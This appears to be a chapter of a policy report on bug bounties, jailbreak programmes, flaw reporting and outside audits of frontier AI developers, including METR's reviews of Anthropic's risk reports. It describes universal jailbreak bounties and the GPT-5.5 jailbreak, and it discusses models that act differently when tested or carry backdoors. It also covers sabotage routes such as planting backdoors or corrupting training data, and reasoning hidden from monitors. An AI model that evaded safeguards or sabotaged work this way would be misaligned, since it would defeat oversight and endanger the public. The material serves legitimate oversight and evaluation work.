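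Ratings on this scale change as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a security hole in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores 0. Such changes are reasonable in a measure of danger but would make the scale an awkward basis for pay. A bounty hunter could also earn less by being discreet, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets no points for ease of discovery. Anthropic has not proposed to pay by the scale, though it invites researchers to submit hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne.

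### What the programmes pay for

Piao and colleagues counted how many company policies include or exclude each type of AI flaw. Nine policies included unauthorised access to data and none excluded it. Nine included theft of the model itself and one excluded it. Ten included prompt injection and four excluded it. More policies excluded jailbreaks than included them, by eight to three, and the same was true of hallucinations (false statements that a model invents), by six to one.

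The companies mostly pay for flaws that let an attacker harm a customer or the company. Google told bug hunters that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The limited impact is a fair reason not to pay for jailbreaks that only produce rude language, but a poor one when the user wants help with a weapon, because the victims will be outside the session.

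Google sends many such problems to a separate programme for abuse, where it rates reports by their likely impact and probability. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its main vulnerability reward programme. Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for AI flaws. By August 2025 it had changed its AI terms more often than any other company that Piao and colleagues studied, mainly to adjust its criteria and prices. Across the industry, they found 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices as for other flaws, four paid less, and nine generally paid more, though never above the top price for a conventional security flaw.

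OpenAI runs a security bounty for conventional flaws, such as access to data beyond a user's permissions, and a newer safety bounty for AI-specific ones. The safety bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with recommended fixes. The safety bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks. For biology, OpenAI instead runs private programmes that offer their top prize for a universal jailbreak and may pay smaller sums for partial success.

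In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased set of safeguards, as The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* reported. In early 2025 it ran a challenge on its Constitutional Classifiers, which apply written principles about what the model may discuss, and then invited selected researchers to attack an updated version. Plushcap's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives the new maximum as $25,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the standing offer that followed, which also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks.

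OpenAI's offers define the task more narrowly. The top prize in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required one prompt that, in an empty chat, would get the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers without setting off moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the prize.

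| Offer | What the hunter had to do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Find a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Find a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Get GPT-5 to answer ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Get GPT-5.5 to answer five questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
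| OpenAI, July 2026 | Find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |

OpenAI announced the larger reward without explaining the increase. It may be a sign that the safeguards have become harder to break, or OpenAI may have wanted more applicants. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. That is prudent when the prize is for finding a way to get help with biological weapons, but the public then has to rely on OpenAI to learn whether anyone has won.

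### Where hunters look

In a contest the organisers set the tasks, but bounty hunters choose where to look within the scope, and the money influences their choice. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied payments by 35 public software programmes on HackerOne. Finds usually peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the launch. If hunters make ten finds in the first week, this formula gives about four in the tenth week and two in the fifty-second. Some programmes differed, such as Twitter's, which received finds at a nearly constant rate.

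Later finds in a programme paid more on average, but not enough to offset the falling chance of making them. Maillart and colleagues estimated that a hunter's chance of making a k-th find in the same programme falls as 1/k^1.85, while the hunter's total reward grows as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as 1/k^0.45, so the tenth find has about a third of the expected payoff of the first. For a hunter who moves between programmes, the expected payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19. These figures leave out the hunter's time, which was not in the data. Including it would probably make staying in one programme even less attractive, since hunters find the easy flaws first.

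New programmes also drew hunters away from existing ones. For each programme that opened in a given month, the others received at least one fewer report on average, although older programmes lost less than young ones. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new people over trying harder to keep existing ones, because each person brings different skills and soon runs out of flaws those skills can find. In their data, a programme with twice as many hunters found slightly more than twice as many flaws. That doesn't prove recruiting works, since a programme with many easy flaws will also attract more people.

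The incentives are probably similar for AI models. A new model gives hunters a new target, so a developer can expect a burst of reports after each release and may want extra staff ready to handle them. Maillart and colleagues suggest announcing major updates to hunters and temporarily raising rewards. A month with few reports is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the hunters may have moved to a competitor's new programme.

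OpenAI's biology programme admits only selected applicants, which gives up some of the benefit of a crowd. Maillart and colleagues warn that such selection is expensive and reduces the range of skills. The secrecy is probably worth it for biology, but an open programme makes more sense for hijacked agents, because anyone who can edit a web page could be the attacker.

### The cost of sorting reports

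Somebody has to read every report, including the worthless ones. If staff spend an hour on each report and 5 per cent are valid, they spend 20 hours per valid report, before the company has paid a bounty or repaired anything. If 15 per cent are valid, the figure drops to less than seven hours. A fall in quality can therefore ruin a programme even if the number of reports stays the same.

This happened to curl, a free tool for transferring data, whose maintainers had run a bounty since 2019. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg (2024) counted 477 reports, of which 15.4 per cent described real security holes and another 19.4 per cent described ordinary bugs. By July 2025, about 5 per cent of that year's reports had described real security holes, according to Stenberg (2025) in *Death by a thousand slops*. He classed about 20 per cent as "AI slop", plausible-looking text that a model had written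 about flaws that didn't exist.

Obvious slop doesn't explain the whole decline. Without it, only about 6 per cent of reports would have been valid. Stenberg suspected that AI had also written many of the other bad reports, but he couldn't be sure. Curl received about two reports a week, which a large developer would hardly notice, but curl has far fewer people to read them.

The maintainers stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. By then, according to the website CoClaw, the programme had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. They kept accepting reports and, CoClaw says, returned to HackerOne in February without offering bounties. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports written with the help of AI. AI had made it easier both to find real flaws and to invent false ones, and the bounty encouraged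 people to submit either. It's unclear from one software project how badly AI developers' own bounties suffer from this, though they face the same incentive.

Simple rules did not help curl much. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts. Some AI companies have a similar disclosure rule, but it will probably reveal AI use only when reporters are honest about it.

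Requiring a deposit with each report would reduce the incentive to send low-effort reports in bulk. Suppose such a report has a 1 per cent chance of earning $500. Each one earns $5 on average, so it makes sense to send hundreds. If the sender must put down $10 and loses it when the report is invalid, each one loses about $5 on average. A careful hunter whose reports have a 40 per cent chance would still make $194 per report on average. But the company and the hunter may honestly disagree about whether a model flaw is valid, and the company would be both judging the report and keeping the deposit if it rejected it. A deposit would also keep out people who can't spare the money or who found a flaw by accident and don't want a reward.

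Companies could instead use reputation scores to read reports from proven hunters first. This saves time, but it means reading newcomers' reports last, and Maillart and colleagues found that programmes depend on newcomers.

Automated triage may be more promising. In the earlier example, software might help a person check each report in six minutes and discard 600 of the 1,000. The staff would spend 100 hours on this and 400 on the remaining reports, or ten hours per valid report instead of 20. If they wrongly discarded ten of the 50 valid reports, the time per valid report would rise to 12.5 hours, and ten flaws would stay open. The open flaws matter more than the extra time, because one of them could be serious.

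Model flaws have an advantage here because a program can rerun a reported prompt a hundred times overnight and count how often it works, which is what OpenAI's 50 per cent rule requires. The program can't judge as easily whether the result is harmful, so a person still has to review the cases that pass.

### Protecting people who report flaws

Researchers who follow a bug bounty's rules have permission to test, but they may not have it for flaws outside the bounty's scope, which include most jailbreaks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that the terms of service that developers use to deter misuse also deter research. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it to, which breaks those terms. Developers had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

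The 2024 paper relies largely on its authors' experience and conversations with colleagues, so it can't show how common such suspensions were. It does describe how fear of suspension affects people's work. Some choose milder subjects or wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Others share their findings only with close contacts, so the developer may never hear of the flaw.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbor). A suspension is less frightening than a lawsuit but probably more likely, and it can end a project at once.

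One objection to the proposal is that criminals would claim to be researchers. To address this, developers could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or they could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Delegating the choice would reduce favouritism towards researchers with friends at the company, but the chosen institutions would have to vet strangers and might be blamed for a bad choice. Appeals would be easier to introduce, but the research would stop until the developer had decided.

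The legal promise has become fairly common in policies that mention AI. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbor clauses in 67 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent of other policies. The policies that mention AI are also more detailed in most other respects, so the 2024 proposal may have had little to do with the difference. The figures also don't show what the clauses cover, and a company may protect people who report a data leak but not those who study jailbreaks.

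There is less evidence of the technical promise to protect researchers from account bans. OpenAI stopped its enforcement system from banning UK AISI's testers in 2025, but that was an arrangement with a government institute. Ordinary researchers need similar protection, especially under OpenAI's safety bounty, because a hunter who wants to show that she can evade a ban has to behave like the abusers OpenAI wants to keep out.

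Neither promise overrides criminal law. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has advised against charging people for good-faith security research, but much AI safety research looks for harmful answers instead of security holes. Sexual images of children are the clearest problem. In some places, possessing them is a crime whatever the person's intentions, even if a model generated them. A researcher who saves such an image as proof of a flaw, or sends it to the developer, may therefore break the law.

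### One report for several developers

FLARE-AI, a 2026 project by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, is meant to make AI flaws easier to report. The team compared 12 places to report them, including forms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, government and university security teams, and incident databases. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53.

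Longer forms were not always more useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the reporter reached it (through a website, say, or another company's product) and where the reporter was, since laws differ. Most forms asked only for the model's name. Only Google's form and that of CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, which determines how quickly a developer must act. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

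A single form for reporting AI flaws draws on consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations. A reporter first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material showing children. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs her to the proper authorities. Otherwise, her answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but she can fill in up to 30.

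The FLARE-AI form produces a report that both people and computers can read. The person reporting the flaw can download the report and handle it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to the developers, security agencies and databases they select. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

For a jailbreak that works on five companies' models, a shared form could replace five separate ones. It also makes it easier to send a bad report to all five companies, each of which would have to triage it. The companies can still disagree about whether the flaw is in scope, how serious it is and whether to pay. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports this way, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

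## Outside evaluations and audits, and the access they need

Red teamers and bounty hunters report individual flaws. Even after fixing many of them, a developer can't say how safe its model is, because nobody knows how many remain. So developers also ask outsiders to assess broader questions, such as what a model can do, whether the company tested it properly, or whether the company does what it claims, and each question requires different evidence.

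### What an outsider is entitled to conclude

An outside evaluation describes how a model behaved under particular conditions. For example, an evaluator can fairly write that in three weeks, with a specific version and set of tools, her team got the model to do A but failed to get it to do B. METR's *Updates* page lists several outside evaluations, including pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

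An outside evaluator's failed attempts are harder to interpret than her successful ones. If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, she can be about 95 per cent confident that such attempts work less than 1 per cent of the time. But she has learned nothing about the kinds of attempt she didn't think of, and the model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

In a review of a developer's method, an outsider reads how the developer tested its model, or how it argues that the model is safe, and judges whether the conclusion follows. She doesn't test the model herself. METR did this kind of review for the gpt-oss experiments. The reviewer can say whether the developer's conclusion is sound, assuming it did what it describes and got the results it reports. She may notice that a survey asked the wrong people, which testing the model wouldn't reveal. But unless she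 also sees the raw results, she can't tell whether the developer reported them correctly.

An audit of the organisation is meant to remove some of these conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information, so that they depend less on the developer's own account. The auditor can then write that, in her opinion, a particular claim was true on a particular date, and that the company met a named standard apart from listed exceptions.

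There are currently few standards to audit a company against. An auditor can always use the company's own safety policy, but a company with a vague policy will then pass more easily than one with a strict policy.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a sound test of one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest. Evaluators may find a released model harmless while the company's engineers use a stronger one that customers never see. Thieves may copy the weights of a model that behaves safely and remove its safeguards. To judge such risks, an auditor has to look at computer security, how the company uses its models internally, and who can overrule the safety staff.

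### How much evaluators get to see

Developers often announce that outsiders had "access" to a model, which can mean many different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

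With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model requests and reads its answers. As part of this access, the developer may also provide a version that refuses nothing, snapshots from different stages of training, and the model's chain of thought, and may let the evaluator switch off the classifiers.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model. The evaluator can fine-tune the model on her own data and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Suppose a model begins a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, so that a product answering the question a million times would do so about a hundred times. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, whereas an evaluator with log-probabilities can estimate the risk from far fewer attempts.

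An outside evaluator with white-box access can inspect and change a model's internal activity as it runs, and train it towards any goal. Researchers have used these methods on models with public weights to find harmful behaviour that prompting had missed.

The information developers give evaluators varies just as widely. A developer may answer only yes or no about its internal test results, or it could describe its methods and margins of error, or hand over the full reports and transcripts. OpenAI, for example, confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Developers can likewise share more or less about the training data, the settings of the released product and the safeguards.

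Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels and match each to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves open what that means in practice.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the chain of thought | Little about training and internal tests, more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
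| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Also detailed test methods and the settings of the released product | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Also internal activity, custom training and direct access to classifiers | Also full internal reports, the make-up of the training data and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

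They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with much greater abilities, and AL3 when a decision to release depends on the result.

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and part of it is inference. For example, they argue that developers should give evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards before release, because the Code requires this for monitoring after release and the security risk is similar. That seems reasonable, but a developer's lawyers could read the Code differently. Even a company that follows "best practice" may not have done enough to comply.

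The name "best practice" is also misleading, because AL1 is the minimum and some evaluators have had less. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For AL2, Charnock and colleagues cite developers that had granted particular items, such as fine-tuning or classifier scores, but no evaluator who received all of AL2 at once. As of January 2026 they knew of no outsider with white-box access to a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed confidential arrangements.

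One kind of access can't always make up for the lack of another. For example, a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. An evaluator could find it by examining the model's internal activity, but almost never by prompting, even if she had read all the training data. And an evaluator with only a week won't have time to read a thousand pages of internal reports.

Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access, since log-probabilities can help reveal a model's size and design, longer tests can delay a release, and staff have to supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think that frontier developers could provide AL2 today. Evaluators can use most of these tools remotely, so the weights never leave the developer's servers.

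### How much deception a finding can survive

Even an evaluator with excellent access has to trust that the company gave her the right model and the right documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far an audit's conclusions depend on that trust.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3 they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't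 yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Access levels and assurance levels have similar abbreviations but measure different things. An evaluator with AL3 access could inspect every number inside a model and still have no way of knowing whether customers use that model. She could then offer only low assurance about the company, even if her findings about the model were excellent.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has dozens of authors, several of whom work for organisations that already assess developers, including METR and Apollo. They have an interest in a larger market for audits. But the paper's scale isn't very favourable to them, since it puts the best existing work at the lowest level.

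### One claim at every level

Suppose a developer claims that "our safeguards block help with biological weapons". The developer may mean that its classifiers stop 99 per cent of harmful requests from ordinary users, while a reader may think that nobody can get such help. An auditor first has to establish which models and requests the claim covers, what counts as help, and how much effort an attacker is supposed to need.

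At AL1, evaluators first question a version of the model that refuses nothing, to learn whether it knows anything worth blocking. They then attack the full product, and repeat the attacks with the classifiers off to see how much the model's trained refusals contribute. If they find no universal jailbreak, they can report that a skilled team failed to find one in 20 business days.

At AL2 she can also see how the classifiers respond to each attempt. If the score for a harmful request falls each time she rewords it, she knows her changes are helping, and may succeed in a day where a black-box attacker would have given up. At AL3 she can run the classifier by itself on a very large set of requests, check where the developer set the threshold, and read the attacks the developer used to train it. She might discover that they were nearly all in English. She could then estimate how many requests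 of each kind get through, instead of reporting only whether her team got through.

But the claim is about the safeguards that protect the public, and a classifier can pass all these tests without being switched on everywhere. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". If the gap was in what the classifiers covered, as the description suggests, an evaluator could have tested them for months without finding it.

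The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define for audits in general might apply to this claim as follows.

An auditor at AAL-1 runs her own attacks, so she doesn't rely on the company's test scores, but she still has to take its word that she is attacking the configuration customers use. If an engineer gives her a stricter one, by mistake or on purpose, her conclusion will be wrong.

At AAL-2 she also asks for records of which classifiers screened which traffic and interviews the engineers who would know about exceptions. She would have a good chance of finding an honest oversight like Anthropic's. To deceive her, the company would need false records and several employees willing to tell the same story.

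At AAL-3, an auditor might take the records directly from the company's systems at times she chooses, so that managers could no longer select what she sees. At AAL-4, she would also have to rule out the possibility that the company secretly runs a second service without classifiers. One way would be to account for all the company's computing power, which nobody can yet do reliably. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the things that auditors should be able to examine.

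The finding would also need an expiry date, because a developer may retrain a classifier or add a new product the following week. Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically when the conditions it was based on no longer hold.

### The missing retest of GPT-5.5

A case from April 2026 shows why that matters, although it concerned hacking rather than biology. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5, which UK AISI judged the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had kept a similarly capable model, Mythos, from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from people it hadn't vetted.

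Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But UK AISI could not run proper tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

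The public knew that an earlier version of the safeguards had failed, and had OpenAI's assurance that the final one was better. It probably was, since OpenAI had a specific attack to work on and outside testers to try the result. But a new variation of the attack might still have worked. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the next universal jailbreak would take an expert seven hours or seven hundred, which would be a far more serious project for a criminal group.

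It was also unclear whether OpenAI's monitoring and account bans would have stopped a real attacker before the sixth hour. Transformer acknowledges that GPT-5.5 may have been safe to release, but objects that people had to take this on trust.

More of the access that Charnock and colleagues describe wouldn't necessarily have helped. Their access levels specify what evaluators can see and for how long, but don't guarantee a retest after a fix. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that evaluators end up testing something different from the released product. Under the rule that findings lapse when conditions change, UK AISI's result expired as soon as OpenAI altered the safeguards, and no independent result replaced it before the launch.

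In 2025, UK AISI attacked each new version of OpenAI's biological safeguards, an arrangement that would have avoided this. It took months, and few developers will hold back a finished model for that long. A rule that would delay releases less is to reserve the last few days before a release for testing by the people who broke the safeguards, and to publish their findings, including any made after the launch.

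### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No developer has yet had a full audit of the kind that Brundage and colleagues propose. The closest are the five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026. No outside standard existed for most of this work, so METR had to decide what would count as a convincing case.

The earliest review is still a useful example of how to do this. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, such as planting backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models or distorting a government's decisions. It also argued more generally that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

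For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its drafts, a critical review by one of its own teams, samples from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier judgement of how autonomous the model was. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It followed up in writing and in calls with staff, asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

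METR graded the evidence and the reasoning for each claim separately. It agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes to sabotage but only "mostly" agreed with two of the general claims. Its main objection was that Anthropic had relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, and the model might act on an "instinctual" bad motive that never appeared there. METR thought this unlikely in a model this limited and still judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low.

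The exchange improved the report. An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version had nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. METR also compared the redacted and unredacted texts. It found that Anthropic had marked every cut, so readers of the public version could trust that no text had been removed without notice. It judged the cuts reasonable because they protected commercial secrets or information that could help someone misuse the models.

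In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, the one dated 11 February and a revision that it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the revision generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. Because METR published its reviews of both versions, readers can see what it thought before Anthropic made changes. (METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), worked differently: each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.)

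METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its own weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

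A deeper problem was that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research. A model that can't replace researchers may still make them much faster, and dangerous abilities would then arrive sooner than the company had planned for. Asking staff whether the model could replace them wouldn't reveal such a speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and in the months since the release there had been no public reports of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The review would have sounded like an endorsement if it had not separated the question of whether the conclusion was true from whether Anthropic had proved it. But a model that the company has only just built has no record of public use for a reviewer to consider.

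Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report. METR took these into account in an updated review but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version with similar changes, and promised another review if any further changes affected its opinion.

The next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because the company's best tests had become too easy for the models. METR reviewed two of the report's chapters with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication,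 but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

For the chapter on automated research, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic had set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. In August the company said it had not reached the threshold, which gave METR a fairly definite claim to check.

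The reviewers saw test scores for three internal models, each stronger than any on the market, along with data on computing power, training methods and staff numbers. They held about 15 interviews, from which Anthropic excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases it withheld information altogether. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes METR's finding that the models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

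These figures put Anthropic close to its threshold, but it could be above or below it. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone would produce about 1.8 years of progress in one year, but the uncertainty in that estimate is far larger than the gap between it and the threshold. The figures are also for October, while Anthropic's claim was about the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

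This time readers could check much less of the reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His defence, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

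His argument about competitors has some force, since a public guide to faster AI research would add to the danger that METR was measuring. But Anthropic could still show the full text to a second group of reviewers under the same secrecy, and they could tell the public whether they reached the same conclusion.

The 11-week assessment had some features of assurance level AAL-2, including internal records and staff interviews. However, it covered only one question, and METR relied on Anthropic's employees to collect much of the data. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have collected data selectively. There is no sign that Anthropic did, and METR's conclusion was less favourable to Anthropic than the one in the company's own report.

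## Independence of outside reviewers

METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own research threshold because Anthropic had given up the right to block such findings. Most outside reviewers have had less freedom. A developer can influence what a reviewer writes even if she works for another organisation, though people tend to call such a reviewer independent. Readers can identify most of these influences by asking five questions.

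An outside reviewer's independence depends on who selects her, who pays her, who sets the scope of her review, who may edit or block publication, and what other business she or her firm has with the developer. A developer that chooses its reviewers can choose lenient ones and not invite severe ones back. If the developer also pays the reviewer, she may worry about her next contract. A reviewer who may look at only one model can write an honest report and still miss the problem in another. A consulting firm that works with a developer on other projects could lose much more than its reviewing fee if they fall out.

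A reviewer's funding does not always determine whether it can publish freely. A non-profit that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to publish, while a paid contractor may not.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any observer does. The French technology site Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

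Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, Reuters reported in October 2026. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact confidential passages. The top tier gives them access similar to an employee's and much the same publication rights as the middle tier.

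METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Its six embedded employees see roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The embedded employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal design (architecture). Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details, with internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Others at METR can't see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

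Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. METR's right to object gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, and without it readers might never learn that anything was missing. But readers still can't check the missing evidence, as METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic showed.

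SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting small with a new partner is reasonable, since Anthropic wants to know whether the partner can keep secrets and has the necessary skills. But SecureBio has to write its review while Anthropic is deciding whether to give it those rights and access, which makes harsh criticism awkward.

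Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture bought in 2026, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. One of Anthropic's four requirements for evaluators is independence: they must have no stake in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is so large that the fee alone may not make it dependent on Anthropic, but the joint business is a stronger reason to doubt its independence.

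CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the work is important and urgent and that there is no settled system for funding evaluators. Anthropic thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes much of OpenAI's announcement and of Apollo's account of its terms.

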